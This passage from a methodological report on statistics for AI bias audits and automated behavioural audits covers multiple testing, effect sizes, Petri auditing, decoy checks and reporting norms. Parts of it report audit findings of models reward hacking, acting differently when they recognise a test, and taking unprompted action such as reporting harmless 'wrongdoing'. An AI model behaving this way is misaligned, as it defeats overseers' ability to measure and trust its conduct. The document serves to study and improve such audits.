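Elbouanani and colleagues report about 20 comparisons with p-values below .01 and describe no correction for multiple tests in their statistical methods. Their largest findings would remain significant after correction. For example, the gap between left-wing and right-wing politicians is about 12 standard errors from zero. Some smaller findings could lose significance, such as the finding that newer Qwen models are slightly more biased than older ones of the same size (Cohen's *d* = 0.054). In a paired test on 2,412 names, this difference would be about 2.7 standard errors from zero, with a p-value of about .008, which is above the .0025 threshold of a Bonferroni correction for 20 tests.

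Abeliuk and colleagues corrected their comparisons of individual words for multiple testing, but not their tests across domains, models and measures. They acknowledge this, call the patterns across domains descriptive, and recommend that future audits use hierarchical control of the false discovery rate. Their 12 measures, nine domains and three models allow up to 324 tests for class alone, of which about 16 would be significant by chance if no differences existed.

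The audit's clearest results concern employment advice from GPT-4o mini. Users with high-status names received more positive responses (*d* = 0.48), with more complex sentences (0.33) and higher scores for helpfulness (0.26). Responses to low-status names contained more hedges such as "perhaps" (0.23) and more emphatic words such as "clearly" (0.27). If all 354 responses were independent, only the difference in positivity would pass a Bonferroni correction for 324 tests, and even that result depends on the four first names used.

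Young and Matthews corrected for multiple comparisons in two ways. They first applied Holm's method to the comparisons of seven patient groups with White men, separately for each configuration, outcome, type of cue and set of cases. Six differences remained significant, all of them higher pain ratings or more frequent opioid offers for Black patients. When they applied the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure to all 1,386 comparisons together, no differences remained significant.

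Neither family of comparisons quite fits the claim that a particular configuration treats some group of patients differently. Each configuration tested on the clinician-written cases has 42 comparisons on those cases (seven groups × three outcomes × two types of cue). Applying Holm's method to each configuration's 42 would leave only one of the six differences significant, the 0.17-point higher rating that a model called Beam gave Black women.

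The 1,386 comparisons include 672 on the six original cases, where the smallest possible p-value is .031. These 672 comparisons could never pass the correction, but including them made the threshold stricter for the others. This did not affect the outcome, since no comparison would have passed even without them.

The six differences are weak evidence of a real effect. They come from five of the 102 families that used the clinician-written cases, and chance alone would produce about five such families if there were no real differences and every test had exactly the intended error rate. But all six favor the same race, which would be surprising if chance alone produced them. The average rating for Black patients was also higher than for White patients in 15 of 17 configurations when the prompt stated race, but the median difference was only 0.03 points. The configurations shared the same cases,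 so the 15 results are not independent.

How a test is implemented can affect which results count as significant. Young and Matthews first estimated p-values from 10,000 random sign patterns. Between two interim runs, one corrected p-value moved from .064 to .044 although its data had not changed. They then increased the number of patterns to 200,000 and gave each comparison its own fixed random seed.

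### Effect sizes and missing answers

Elbouanani and colleagues report a gap between left-wing and right-wing politicians with a Cohen's *d* of 0.96, which is large by convention. They divided the gap by the standard deviation between politicians' averages, which is only about 0.10 because each average covers roughly 800,000 answers. The gap is only 0.092 standard deviations when measured against the variation between names in a single sentence.

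They also measured whether bias affected accuracy, using the F1-score, a measure of correct classification from 0 to 1. Most names had scores close to the average, but North Korea's was 0.10 lower on average and 0.16 lower when models judged credibility. These losses are easier to interpret than *d* because they show how often a name leads a model to choose the wrong label.

Gaebler and colleagues expressed their score gaps in standard deviations, then calculated how many more applicants from one group would pass each possible cutoff. The largest differences occurred at the highest cutoffs. An employer that interviews only applicants who score 5 could therefore see a larger gap than one that interviews everyone who scores at least 3.

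Tamkin and colleagues used log-odds, partly because a yes rate that is already 95 percent can't rise much further. A score of 1 on their scale is equivalent to raising the chance of a yes from 50 to 73 percent.

Young and Matthews reported differences in points on the pain scale and tested them for equivalence. On the clinician-written cases, 237 of 238 differences in pain ratings were shown to be within a quarter of a point of zero. The results for opioid offers were less conclusive, as nine of the 238 differences were not shown to be within 10 percentage points of zero. In nine of the 17 configurations, the model offered White men an opioid at least 95 percent of the time, so those configurations could hardly reveal a preference for another group.

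Missing answers can also distort a contrast. In the hiring study, 25.7 percent of the responses from Mixtral 8x7B contained no usable rating, and the share was 6.3 percentage points higher for Asian applicants than for White ones. If the missing ratings would have averaged one point lower than the rest, leaving them out would raise the average for Asian applicants by about 0.06 points relative to White ones. Gaebler and colleagues designed the audit to detect gaps of 0.1 points, so a bias of this size would matter. For the other ten models, at most 1.7 percent of responses were unusable.

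### Why audits disagree about direction

Gaebler and colleagues found slightly higher scores for women and for Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants. According to VoxDev's *AI in hiring*, An and colleagues (2025) tested leading models on about 361,000 fictitious résumés and found that the models favored women but disadvantaged Black men.

Most of the choices discussed so far cannot explain a conflict like this. In a balanced design, clustering the errors, adding random effects or correcting for multiple tests affects the uncertainty but barely changes the estimate. They can lead one auditor to report a bias and another to report none, but they do not turn an advantage into a disadvantage. An analysis can reverse the direction if it compares groups on different applications, as in Vohra and Ravikiran's false reversal, or if it omits failed responses that are more common in one group.

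Averaging over subgroups can also hide or create conflicting results. Gaebler and colleagues used separate terms for race and gender but no interaction between them. Suppose a model rates Black women 0.2 points above White women but Black men 0.1 points below White men. Their analysis would show Black applicants scoring 0.05 points higher on average, even though the model disadvantages Black men. An and colleagues did find a disadvantage for Black men. Tamkin and colleagues also omitted the interaction and list the omission as a limitation. Auditors can check for this problem by reporting results for each combination of race and gender.

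Some conflicting results clearly come from the models. Abeliuk and colleagues used the same names, prompts and analysis for GPT-4o mini and Qwen-2.5 and found opposite effects. GPT-4o mini gave more positive employment advice to users with high-status names, while Qwen-2.5 gave more positive advice to those with low-status names. Qwen-3.6 showed no significant difference in tone.

Developers may also have changed how newer models treat different groups. In *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities* (2025), Gaebler and colleagues hypothesize that the preference for women and minorities comes from training meant to correct earlier biases. Results from audits of pain treatment have also changed over time. The study that introduced the clinician-written cases found differences between racial and gender groups in GPT-2 and GPT-3, but Young and Matthews found no disadvantage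 for Black patients when they gave 50 of these cases to newer models. Different cases can't explain the change in results, but differences in the request or the statistical tests might.

Model generation does not explain every difference between audits, however. Gao and colleagues found that GPT-3.5-turbo favored White-sounding names, whereas Gaebler and colleagues found that it scored minority applicants higher. But the first audit asked for yes-or-no decisions on short profiles, while the second asked for scores on full applications with interview answers. The two teams may also have used different versions of the model.

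Changing only the task can reverse a result. Using the same models and analysis throughout, Elbouanani and colleagues found that the name "Israel" led to more favorable labels than the average country on three tasks, with a mean score of 0.149. On a fourth task, judging violations of international law, its score was −0.427. Similarly, an audit that scores harmful stereotypes, such as OpenAI's study of names, may produce different results from one that scores job applications.

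Changing a single model's settings can change an audit's results. With reasoning off, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash rated pain 0.14 points higher for patients with Black men's names than for those with White men's names. Turning reasoning on reduced this difference by 0.213 points, which put Black men slightly below White men. The differences for Hispanic men and for Asian men and women also fell, by about 0.15 points. Since these comparisons all use White men as the reference, a rise in the ratings for White men could explain much of the change. Auditors can let readers check this by publishing each group's average as well as the differences.

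The hiring studies by An and colleagues and by Gaebler and colleagues used different applications and different sets of models, so readers cannot tell from the published averages which difference caused the disagreement about race. Researchers could find out by giving both sets of applications to the same models with the same request and reporting the results separately for Black men and Black women.

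## Automated audits that search for failures

Researchers who do not know which failures to expect can have a language model search for them instead of sending a fixed list of prompts. An auditor model invents a scenario and steers the conversation, the model under test (the target) responds, and one or more judge models score the transcript. This can uncover behavior that nobody had thought to test, but the search also selects the most striking results, which makes them harder to interpret.

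### How Petri works

Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, released Petri, a widely used tool of this kind, in October 2025. A researcher writes seed instructions, which briefly describe situations to explore, such as an AI agent finding evidence of fraud in its employer's files. The auditor model turns each seed into a full scenario by writing the target's standing instructions, playing the users, and making up tools and their results. It can also rewind the conversation to try another approach, or write the opening words of the target's response. Judge models then score the transcript from 0 to 1 on dimensions such as deception.

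Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) tested ten models on 181 seeds. Two auditor models each ran every seed once, giving 362 transcripts per target. Three judges scored each transcript, giving 1,086 scores per target on each dimension. Because those scores come from only 181 scenarios, the method used to calculate the error bars matters a good deal. Anthropic describes them as 95 percent confidence intervals but doesn't explain how it calculated them.

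Suppose half of the variance of a score comes from the seed, 30 percent from differences between transcripts of the same seed, and 20 percent from judges disagreeing about a transcript. As a share of the variance of a single score, the variance of a target's average is then

0.5/181 + 0.3/362 + 0.2/1,086 = 0.0038

This is the precision of about 265 independent scores, so treating all 1,086 as independent would make the error bar about half as wide as it should be. The simplest remedy is to average the six scores for each seed and calculate the standard error from the 181 averages.

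To compare two targets, an auditor should subtract one target's average from the other's on each seed and calculate the standard error from the 181 differences. Some seeds provoke almost every model, and this variation cancels out of the differences. Two models can therefore differ significantly even if their error bars overlap. When Anthropic first released Petri, with 111 seeds, it ranked Claude Sonnet 4.5 slightly ahead of GPT-5 on misaligned behavior, a difference small enough to require a paired test.

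Ten models form 45 pairs, and Anthropic's main chart shows 12 dimensions, so readers can make 540 comparisons. If no two models differed, about 27 of these would still be significant at the .05 level. A Bonferroni correction would require a difference of 3.9 standard errors.

The choice of seeds also affects the results. Anthropic warns that absolute scores depend on how many seeds could elicit each behavior, a number it calls largely arbitrary, and recommends comparing models instead. But rankings can also depend on the seeds. If one model fails mainly when users ask for harmful help and another mainly when it works unsupervised, adding seeds of either kind makes the model that fails on them look worse relative to the other. Anthropic also advises researchers to try draft seeds on a few models and drop the seeds that seem unlikely to be informative. If a researcher keeps the seeds on which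 these pilot models failed, they will look worse than models that fail just as often on other seeds.

### Audits in recent system cards

Anthropic also reports automated audits in its system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models. *Automated Behavioral Audit* describes the company's internal audit, which runs 2,300 sessions per model, drawn from about 1,150 handwritten scenarios and scored on roughly 30 dimensions. The audit has over six times as many scenarios as the public Petri comparison, so its standard errors should be about 2.5 times smaller. But comparing a new model with three earlier ones on 30 dimensions takes 90 tests, and four or five of them would be significant by chance. In its system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic called the model its most aligned to date on this audit, ahead of three other models.

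Even a precise average may not describe ordinary use if the target model recognizes that it is being tested. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), the card for Claude Mythos 5.2 reports that this awareness shaped a substantive choice in 43 percent of audit transcripts, up from 32 percent for Opus 5. The card gives little indication of whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

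To make scenarios more realistic, Petri 2.0 rewrites seeds and uses a classifier to send implausible messages back for revision. Together, these changes produced a median reduction of 47 percent in how often Claude models showed awareness of being tested. They also lowered some models' scores for taking drastic action without being asked. Anthropic read the transcripts and found that the opportunities to misbehave had become less obvious and that some models missed them, which likely explains the lower scores. A lower score after such a change therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the model is safer.

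### How the auditor model's context changes the result

Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026), in *Audit tools of the trade*, tested how far Petri's results depend on what the auditor model knows. They studied coding agents and three behaviors: harmful compliance, sycophancy, and reward hacking, here making a project's checks pass without doing the work. Some auditor models received an unrelated codebase as inspiration for a realistic setting. Others received transcripts of the target on a related benchmark, together with the abstract of the paper that introduced it. Each combination of auditor model, target and context had 20 runs, apart from one with 18. These are the average reward-hacking scores on a scale from 1 to 10:

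| Auditor model | Target | No extra context | Codebase | Transcripts and abstract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 1.7 | 1.4 | 4.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Grok 4.5 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 6.1 |
| Grok 4.5 | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 3.9 | 1.8 | 7.0 |
| Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.5 | 4.8 | 1.3 | 9.1 |

Every column had the same targets, so the differences come from the scenarios the auditor models built. Grok 4.5's scores as a target ranged from 1.3 to 9.1.

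Slater and colleagues averaged the scores of three judges and fitted an ordinal model with terms for the context and for the pairing of auditor model and target. The codebase multiplied the odds of exceeding any score by 0.28 and the transcripts multiplied them by 24.7. Both effects were significant after a Holm correction for the two comparisons. If half of the runs exceeded some score without extra context, about 22 percent would exceed it with the codebase. If 10 percent exceeded a score without extra context, about 73 percent would exceed it with the transcripts.

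The pooled factor for the codebase combines very different results from individual model pairs. The factor was 0.03 when Grok 4.5 audited itself, but the two pairs with GPT-5.6 Sol as the auditor showed no clear effect. Their scores were already so close to the minimum that they could hardly fall.

The transcripts may have mattered little. In a follow-up, Slater and colleagues gave the auditor models only the abstract, which describes how models cheat on impossible coding tasks, and this produced most of the increase. They then tried five reward-hacking seeds written by other researchers, using the same judges. The codebase lowered scores in three of the four pairs, but the transcripts no longer had an effect. The main experiment had used one seed for each behavior, so its 20 runs repeated the same instructions. Its very small p-values therefore apply to that seed and not to reward-hacking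 audits in general.

Slater and colleagues found no consistent effect for sycophancy or harmful compliance. Five of the 12 contrasts for individual pairs had p-values below .05, but the smallest was .025, so none would survive a Holm correction for 12 tests. They present these contrasts as descriptive. They had to leave GPT-5.6 Sol out of the harmful-compliance analysis because its provider's safeguards blocked the audits unless it had the codebase.

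A low score can mean that the auditor model missed a problem. Researchers should compare target models using the same auditor models and context, and check whether the ranking holds with other auditor models.

### Testing a discovered pattern on new scenarios

Automated audits often produce explanations as well as scores, for example that a model deceives users mainly when it has a deadline. Suppose an auditor has 160 transcripts, 40 percent of which show a failure, and checks 100 unrelated properties of the scenarios, each present in half of them. Even if none of the properties affects the failure rate, the largest gap between transcripts with and without a given property will typically be about 21 percentage points, with a p-value of about .007.

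A correction for 100 tests would deal with this. But if a person or a language model proposes a pattern after reading the transcripts, the forking-paths problem returns, because there is no list of tests to correct for. The auditor then needs data that played no part in the search:

1. Before anyone reads the transcripts, divide the seeds at random into a discovery set and a holdout set. Keep all transcripts of one seed together, because they resemble each other.
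2. Search the discovery set in any way.
3. Write down each pattern to be tested, including its direction and the test.
4. Test those patterns once on the holdout set, correcting for the number written down.

A valid test on a holdout set controls false positives as well as a plan written before the audit does, however many patterns the search considered. This control is lost if the auditor revises a pattern that failed and tests it again on the same holdout set.

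Splitting the data into discovery and holdout sets lowers statistical power. If a planned test on all the data would detect a difference 80 percent of the time, the same test on half the data would detect it 51 percent of the time, or 20 percent with a Bonferroni correction for ten patterns. These figures assume that the search has already found the pattern. Auditors can avoid most of this loss by using all the existing seeds for discovery and writing new ones for the holdout set.

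### Decoy patterns

Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026), in *Measurement Under Selection*, combine a holdout set with decoys in a procedure called JANUS. It starts from a fixed list of yes-or-no properties of the test questions, such as whether the input is long. For each property, the auditor calculates a gap, which is the error rate on questions that have the property minus the rate on those that don't. The auditor then creates decoys by shuffling a property's labels among the questions, which removes any real connection to the errors. If few decoys show gaps as large as the real properties do, chance is a poor explanation for the real gaps.

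With *L* properties and *K* decoys, the estimated share of false findings at a given threshold is

(*L*/*K*) × decoys above the threshold / properties above the threshold

For example, if five of 41 properties and two of 100 decoys exceed a threshold, the estimate for that threshold is 0.41 × 2 / 5 = 16 percent. JANUS uses the lowest threshold for which this estimate is at most 10 percent. It then confirms a pattern if the gap on the holdout set has the same direction and is at least 10 percentage points.

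The actual false discovery rate can exceed 10 percent. When only one property exceeds the threshold, it passes only if no decoy also exceeds it, because a single decoy would raise the estimate to 41 percent. If no property matters and all 141 gaps are independent draws from the same distribution, the largest gap belongs to one of the 41 real properties 29 percent of the time (41/141). In simulations by Repantis and colleagues based on one benchmark's data, at least one false pattern passed this stage 23 percent of the time with 100 decoys and about 10 percent of the time with 1,000.

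The holdout check removes many of these false patterns. The table shows the final error rates when no pattern is real, alongside those from applying the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure at 10 percent and then the same holdout check. The last two columns come from separate simulations with one real pattern.

| Data | Questions | Any false report, JANUS | Any false report, Benjamini-Hochberg | JANUS confirms a real 10-point gap | Gap that JANUS confirms 80% of the time |
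|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial documents | 160 | 3.3% | 1.4% | 3.3% | 36–37 points |
| MuSiQue | 150 | 2.6% | 1.6% | 3.7% | 36–37 points |
| LongBench v2 | 115 | 8.5% | 1.4% | 1.5% | 46–47 points |

In the last row, JANUS is more likely to report at least one false pattern when no real pattern exists than to confirm a real 10-point gap. These audits were too small to detect moderate effects reliably.

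On the artificial documents, JANUS confirmed six patterns in the errors of Claude Haiku 4.5, five of them related to questions requiring long chains of lookups. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure selected the same six. Neither method confirmed any pattern on the two public benchmarks, MuSiQue and LongBench v2, but this does not rule out gaps of 15 points or more. Shuffling can also produce ordinary p-values, so an auditor with a fixed list of properties has little reason to use decoys instead of Benjamini-Hochberg.

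A separate analysis of LongBench v2 shows that a search can mislead. In the discovery set, 20 of 34 properties had gaps of at least 10 points. Only one of these stood out from the decoys, and its gap shrank from 36 points to 5 on the holdout set.

### Finding side effects of changes to a model

Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, have a language model propose the patterns. Their pipeline compares a model before and after a change, such as an edit to the facts it has learned:

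1. Group similar prompts together and collect responses from both versions.
2. Show a language model 20 pairs of responses from one group and ask it to describe how the versions differ.
3. Give the description to a second language model, which sees responses to other prompts from that group without knowing which version wrote them. It rates from 0 to 100 how well each response matches the original version.
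4. Test whether the original version's responses get higher ratings, and apply the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure at 5 percent to all the descriptions from one collection of prompts.

If the p-values are valid, this limits the expected share of descriptions that pass without helping to tell the versions apart. It does not show that every part of a description is true, because a description that mentions tone, honesty and length could pass because of length alone.

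The p-values may also be too small in some cases because the test treats several responses to the same question as independent. TruthfulQA, one of the three collections of prompts, has only 817 questions, which Pope and colleagues divided into 15 groups of about 54 on average. They generated 20 to 100 responses per question and based each test on 120 to 400 ratings. Keeping each question's responses on one side of the split prevents leakage between discovery and testing, but it does not make those responses independent.

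To check whether the pipeline finds real changes, they instructed a model to adopt one of 36 personas, such as someone interested in acquiring power. At least one description matched the persona in every run, even though they counted only prompts about other personas. On average, 65 percent of the prompt groups revealed the persona, but only 10 percent did when the persona opposed LGBTQ rights, a view the model was reluctant to express.

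Pope and colleagues also tested three real changes to models. After ten edits to one model's factual knowledge, including one that gave Tirana as the city where a man had died, the model often drifted into unrelated talk of Albania, Belarus and the Soviet Union, although a standard yes-or-no personality test had shown almost no change. Another model was trained to forget Harry Potter. None of the 135 descriptions of differences based on personality prompts was validated, but an average of 10 out of 50 were validated when the prompts asked the model to complete sentences, many about people.

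The pipeline found nothing on the personality prompts, which is reassuring, but this result does not measure the false positive rate because the two versions may really differ. Running the pipeline on two sets of responses from the same model would be a direct check.

The pipeline is also likely to miss rare failures. It measures success by the probability that a random response from the original version gets a higher rating than one from the changed version, where 0.5 means no difference. If a share *r* of the changed version's responses were unmistakable and the rest looked the same as before, this probability would be 0.5 + *r*/2. With 400 ratings and 135 descriptions, the probability must be about 0.62 for the pipeline to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a single real difference, so the change must affect about 24 percent of responses. Detecting a change in 1 percent of responses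 would take over 200,000 ratings. The original tests are cheap, at about $0.09 per description, but finding rare failures this way would be expensive.

### Showing that a failure can happen and estimating how often

One verified transcript is enough to prove that a model can behave in a certain way under certain conditions, no matter how many scenarios the audit searched to find it. Anthropic likewise considers individual cases of concerning behavior informative regardless of Petri's average scores. In one set of tests, models working as agents in fictional companies sometimes tried to report "wrongdoing" that the scenario described as harmless, such as dumping clean water into the ocean.

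A claim about a failure has to include the conditions that produced it. For example, reports of wrongdoing became much less common when Anthropic removed the instructions that encouraged the target to act on its own. Whoever runs the audit also has to read the transcript to confirm that the target did what the judge model described and that the auditor model did not write the incriminating words itself.

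This verification matters because judge models raise many false alarms. OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms* reports a study in which AI reviewers caught about 98 percent of reward hacking but raised 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches. At that rate, 60 percent of the flagged transcripts would be false alarms.

Estimating how often a failure occurs requires a defined population of scenarios and a sample from it. If a model never fails on 181 independent scenarios, the 95 percent upper limit on its failure rate is about 1.6 percent. An auditor who treated all 1,086 scores from those scenarios as independent would wrongly calculate a limit of about 0.3 percent. The 1.6 percent limit applies only to scenarios like those sampled and to audits that use the same auditor models.

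Searching also inflates the apparent failure rate. If a target fails in 5 percent of conversations and the auditor model can rewind and try ten independent approaches, it will find a failure in about 40 percent of its sessions. That figure measures how easily a persistent user could provoke the failure, not how often ordinary users would see it.

*Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) is a tool that measures how often and how severely a model shows one behavior that the researcher specifies. Anthropic has since integrated it into Petri 3.0 and handed Petri's development to the nonprofit Meridian Labs. To test Bloom, Anthropic used it to compare ordinary Claude models with versions instructed to show one of ten odd behaviors. Bloom distinguished the two in nine cases, and in the tenth the ordinary model showed the behavior about as often as the instructed one. This supports using Bloom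 to compare models, but the absolute rates still depend on the scenarios it generates.

Small details of a scenario can greatly change these rates. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a tentative test that added a line to a coding task saying the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behavior. With the added line, Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34 to 7 percent, while the earlier Fable 5.1's rate barely changed. An auditor who wants to know how often a model fails in ordinary use should therefore sample real requests, as OpenAI did in its study of names, and use automated searches to decide which failures to look for.

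## What an audit report should state

Readers can judge an audit's results only if the auditor publishes enough detail, whether the audit used a fixed list of prompts or an automated search. Several organizations have issued guidance on evaluating language models, but most of it concerns task performance rather than whether models treat groups of people differently.

### Existing guidance

NIST released the main US guidance on automated evaluation, AI 800-2, as a draft on January 30, 2026, and took comments until March 31, according to its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The draft describes voluntary practices for benchmark evaluations. Government institutes from nine countries and the European Union still relied on it in July, when they published the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026). NIST has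 since released at least two more drafts. One describes how organizations can build their own evaluations, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026). The other, announced in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), is open for comment until February 22, 2027.

According to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), the draft names the randomness of the model's responses and the choice of test questions as two sources of variation in a benchmark score. It warns that an analysis may not account for others, such as the format of the prompt. It also advises evaluators to consider publishing results for each question as well as averages, and to qualify their claims. An audit based on names also has to account for the choice of names.

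The draft focuses on capabilities, although NIST notes that many of the draft's practices also apply to other behavior. Researchers at Princeton University asked NIST to treat repeated runs as a basic requirement and to recommend reporting how much results vary between runs of the same task. EPIC (2026), a privacy organization, and 17 other groups asked NIST to make civil rights principles an explicit requirement and to encourage benchmarks for areas such as housing and lending.

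The International Network's guidance recommends using power analysis to choose the number of questions, running each question several times, and reporting standard errors or intervals. It also recommends checking judge models against human ratings, keeping full logs, and adjusting prompts on one part of the data, typically 70 to 80 percent of the questions, then reporting results only from the rest. But the guidance excludes "propensity evaluations", which measure how likely a model is to behave in a certain way and include behavioral audits. It also doesn't cover how to interpret results or correct for multiple tests.

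Lin's workflow for psychological research on language models comes closer to what an audit needs:

- **Sampling:** Researchers should state the unit of analysis, the number of clusters, and how strongly responses within a cluster resemble each other.
- **Multiple tests:** They should define the family in advance, use Holm's method for a few primary tests, and control the false discovery rate for a limited set of exploratory ones. If the exploration is open-ended, they should report intervals and make no claims of significance. They should also disclose any prompts they tried and abandoned.
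- **Effect sizes:** Because models often vary less than people do, standardized effects can look too large. Lin advises researchers to look for patterns that hold up across different checks.

The workflow's minimum reporting list omits the smallest effect that matters and the smallest effect the study could have detected. Its sample code has random intercepts but no random slopes, although it comes with a note that slopes may be needed. In the running example, an auditor who adapted that code to prompts and names without adding the slope would get false positives about 10 percent of the time.

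Lin also cites psychology's general reporting standards, including a 2018 report for the American Psychological Association and the Psychonomic Society's 2019 guidelines. Lin thinks such standards make disclosure more uniform but do not establish what evidence a claim about a language model needs. The Psychonomic Society recommends designing studies to reach a chosen precision. Lin suggests applying this to repeats, for example by running a test until the 95 percent interval extends no more than 0.2 points on either side of the mean score on a five-point scale. With the running example's residual standard deviation of 0.80, this would take about 62 repeats of one prompt, but the interval would not apply to other prompts or names.

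Kishore's checklist for studies that use language models as raters is the most detailed on variance. It covers every wording of the prompt, every variance component with its interval, and the share of unusable responses. It has no item for multiple tests because it is meant for showing that ratings are dependable, not for comparing groups.

### Proposed norms

The norms in this table are this report's own proposal, not an existing standard.

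| | What to state | Failure it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The estimand, including the models, prompts, people and cues that the conclusion covers | Readers apply a result about 20 names to everyone in a group |
| 2 | The numbers of prompts, names, users, judges and repeats, as well as responses | Readers mistake 4,000 responses for 4,000 independent observations |
| 3 | The model formula and the variance components, with intervals | A missing random effect makes the standard errors too small, and nobody notices |
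| 4 | Every test run, and the family corrected | Chance results look like discoveries |
| 5 | Gaps in their original units with intervals, and the smallest gap that matters | A trivial gap looks important because its p-value is tiny |
| 6 | The detection limit, or minimum detectable effect, for every null result | A weak audit makes a model look fair |
| 7 | Which results were planned and which were exploratory | Readers mistake a pattern found by searching for a confirmed prediction |
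| 8 | Model versions, settings and dates | Nobody can tell whether a later result differs because the model changed |
| 9 | Raw responses, prompts and code | Outsiders cannot check the analysis or try another one |

An audit report should state its estimand first because the other choices depend on it. NIST lists unjustified generalization among the open problems in AI measurement, and in its work on mixed models it asks evaluators to say whether a score applies to one benchmark or to all similar questions.

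Publishing the variance components lets readers answer questions the auditor did not ask. For example, an employer that always uses the same 40 prompts could drop the prompt term and calculate the smaller standard error for its own case.

If a judge model scored the responses, the report should also state how many responses people also scored and how closely the human and judge scores agreed. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) calls running tests on raw judge scores the most dangerous of the common statistical choices in AI evaluation.

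The list of tests should include those from abandoned versions of the audit. If the auditor tried three wordings of the request on all 400 contrasts and published the results for only one, the audit ran 1,200 tests. Some evaluators run no statistical tests, a flaw that *How to Create a Benchmark* (Steunebrink, 2026) lists as frequent in benchmarks for AI agents.

Readers can sometimes estimate an audit's detection limit when the report omits it. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* does this for published claims about compressed models, under two assumptions about the variance. Some claims lack the information needed for a verdict, and the paper labels their figures to show this.

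The raw responses should include the unusable ones, and the report should state what share of each group's responses were unusable. Readers can then check for the kind of bias that missing answers may have caused in Gaebler and colleagues' hiring study.

### A poor results paragraph and a complete one

Suppose the auditor in the running example wrote this:

> We collected 1,920,000 responses from eight leading AI models and found significant bias in hiring. The worst case was M3, which discriminated strongly against group B in nursing (*d* = 1.74, p < .0001). M5 showed no significant differences, so it treats all groups fairly.

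Every number here could be accurate, but readers cannot tell how many points group B lost, that the audit used only 20 names per group, or that M3's result was the largest of 400. The *d* of 1.74 looks large only because the auditor divided a gap of 0.20 points by the small spread of the names' averages. The claim about M5 relies on a non-significant result, which does not prove fairness.

This paragraph, also invented, meets the norms:

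> We estimated how much average scores differ between each of five groups of names and a reference group, for eight named model versions and ten tasks. The conclusions cover applications and names similar to those we sampled. Each task had 40 prompts, 20 names per group and five repeats, or 4,000 scores per group. We filed our plan on October 12, 2026, and queried the models from November 2 to 6 at a temperature of 1. For each of the 400 planned contrasts, we fitted `score ~ group + (1 + group | prompt) + (1 | name)`. Five were significant after a Holm correction for all 400. In the largest, M3 gave nursing applicants with group B names an average score of 3.22 and those with reference names 3.42, a gap of 0.20 points (95 percent interval 0.12 to 0.28, corrected p < .01). The gap had a standard deviation of 0.15 between prompts (0.10 to 0.21). Scores had a standard deviation of 0.10 between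 names (0.07 to 0.14) and a residual standard deviation of 0.80. Pooling all 400 estimates reduced the gap to 0.11 points (0.05 to 0.18), so it may be smaller than 0.10 points, the smallest gap that matters under a threshold we set in advance. Equivalence tests showed that 134 of the other 395 gaps were below 0.10 points and were inconclusive for 261, including 33 of M5's 50. After correction, the audit had 80 percent power to detect a gap of 0.20 points. In an unplanned comparison, M3's gap looked larger for applicants with a career break, but we have not tested this on new applications. We ran no other tests. In every group, 0.4 percent of responses had no usable score. Our repository contains all 400 estimates, the prompts, the raw responses and the code.

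The second paragraph is much longer, but an auditor could move the variance components and settings to a methods section. The estimand, the number of tests, the gap in points and the undetermined results should stay next to the main finding, because many readers will read nothing else.

The auditor should also explain why they chose 0.10 points. Under the earlier assumptions about interviews, a gap of that size would mean about four fewer interviews per 100 applications for group B.

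### Priorities for a small team

The International Network calls it an open question which practices evaluators with few resources should put first. One reasonable approach is to start with information that nobody can recover later:

1. Save the raw responses, prompts and code, along with the model versions, settings and dates.
2. Keep a log of every test and mark the planned ones. Memory is a poor substitute, especially after weeks of adjusting prompts.
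3. State the estimand and the number of prompts, names, users, judges and repeats. This takes a few sentences.
4. Report gaps in points or percentage points, with intervals that account for both prompts and names. Two-way clustering is enough if both are numerous.
5. Give the detection limit for null results. For a single planned test, this means multiplying the standard error by 2.8.
6. State the smallest gap that matters. This comes late because readers who have the interval can apply their own threshold, although a team that wants to claim equivalence must choose one before seeing the data.
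7. Publish the variance components and the formula of a full mixed model. This takes the most expertise, and someone else can do it later from the raw responses.

A small team can also save money by asking a narrower question. Testing one planned contrast for one model and one task, with 40 prompts, 20 names in each of two groups and no repeats, takes 1,600 responses. With the running example's variances, the standard error is 0.056 points and the detection limit is about 0.16. The full audit of 1.92 million responses has a detection limit of 0.20 for each contrast after correcting for 400 tests. The small audit is therefore more likely to detect a gap in the contrast it tests, but it provides no information about the other 399.

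If the team needs a judge model, it should use more than one before adding repeat ratings from the same model. In Kishore's simulated data, four ratings per response gave a generalizability coefficient of .88 when they came from two models and two wordings, compared with .84 for one model and four wordings.

### Objections to the norms

Most of the norms would cost auditors little, because they only involve publishing information the auditors already have, and 1.92 million numerical scores take up little storage. Having people check a judge model's scores costs more, but without that check the auditor cannot know how much the judge's errors affect the result.

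Publishing everything can also cause harm, because real users' requests may contain private information and developers could train a model on published prompts so that it passes the next audit. The International Network notes that keeping questions or answers private reduces the risk of such training. An auditor could publish half of the prompts and let independent researchers inspect the rest under a confidentiality agreement. For private conversations, the auditor could publish the scores without the text.

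Auditors could also follow reporting rules without thinking, for example by copying a formula they don't understand or by adopting 0.10 points as the smallest gap that matters because another audit did. Lin's workflow is a tutorial and does not test whether following it makes findings more reliable. The norms proposed here are also untested.

Readers can check some of the reported numbers against each other, which they couldn't do with a checklist. Suppose an auditor reports a standard error of 0.018 points, 20 names per group and a standard deviation between names of 0.10 points. The variation between names alone would contribute √(2 × 0.10²/20), or 0.032 points, so the reported standard error is too small for any claim about names outside the audit. A reader can find this mistake if the report gives all three numbers.

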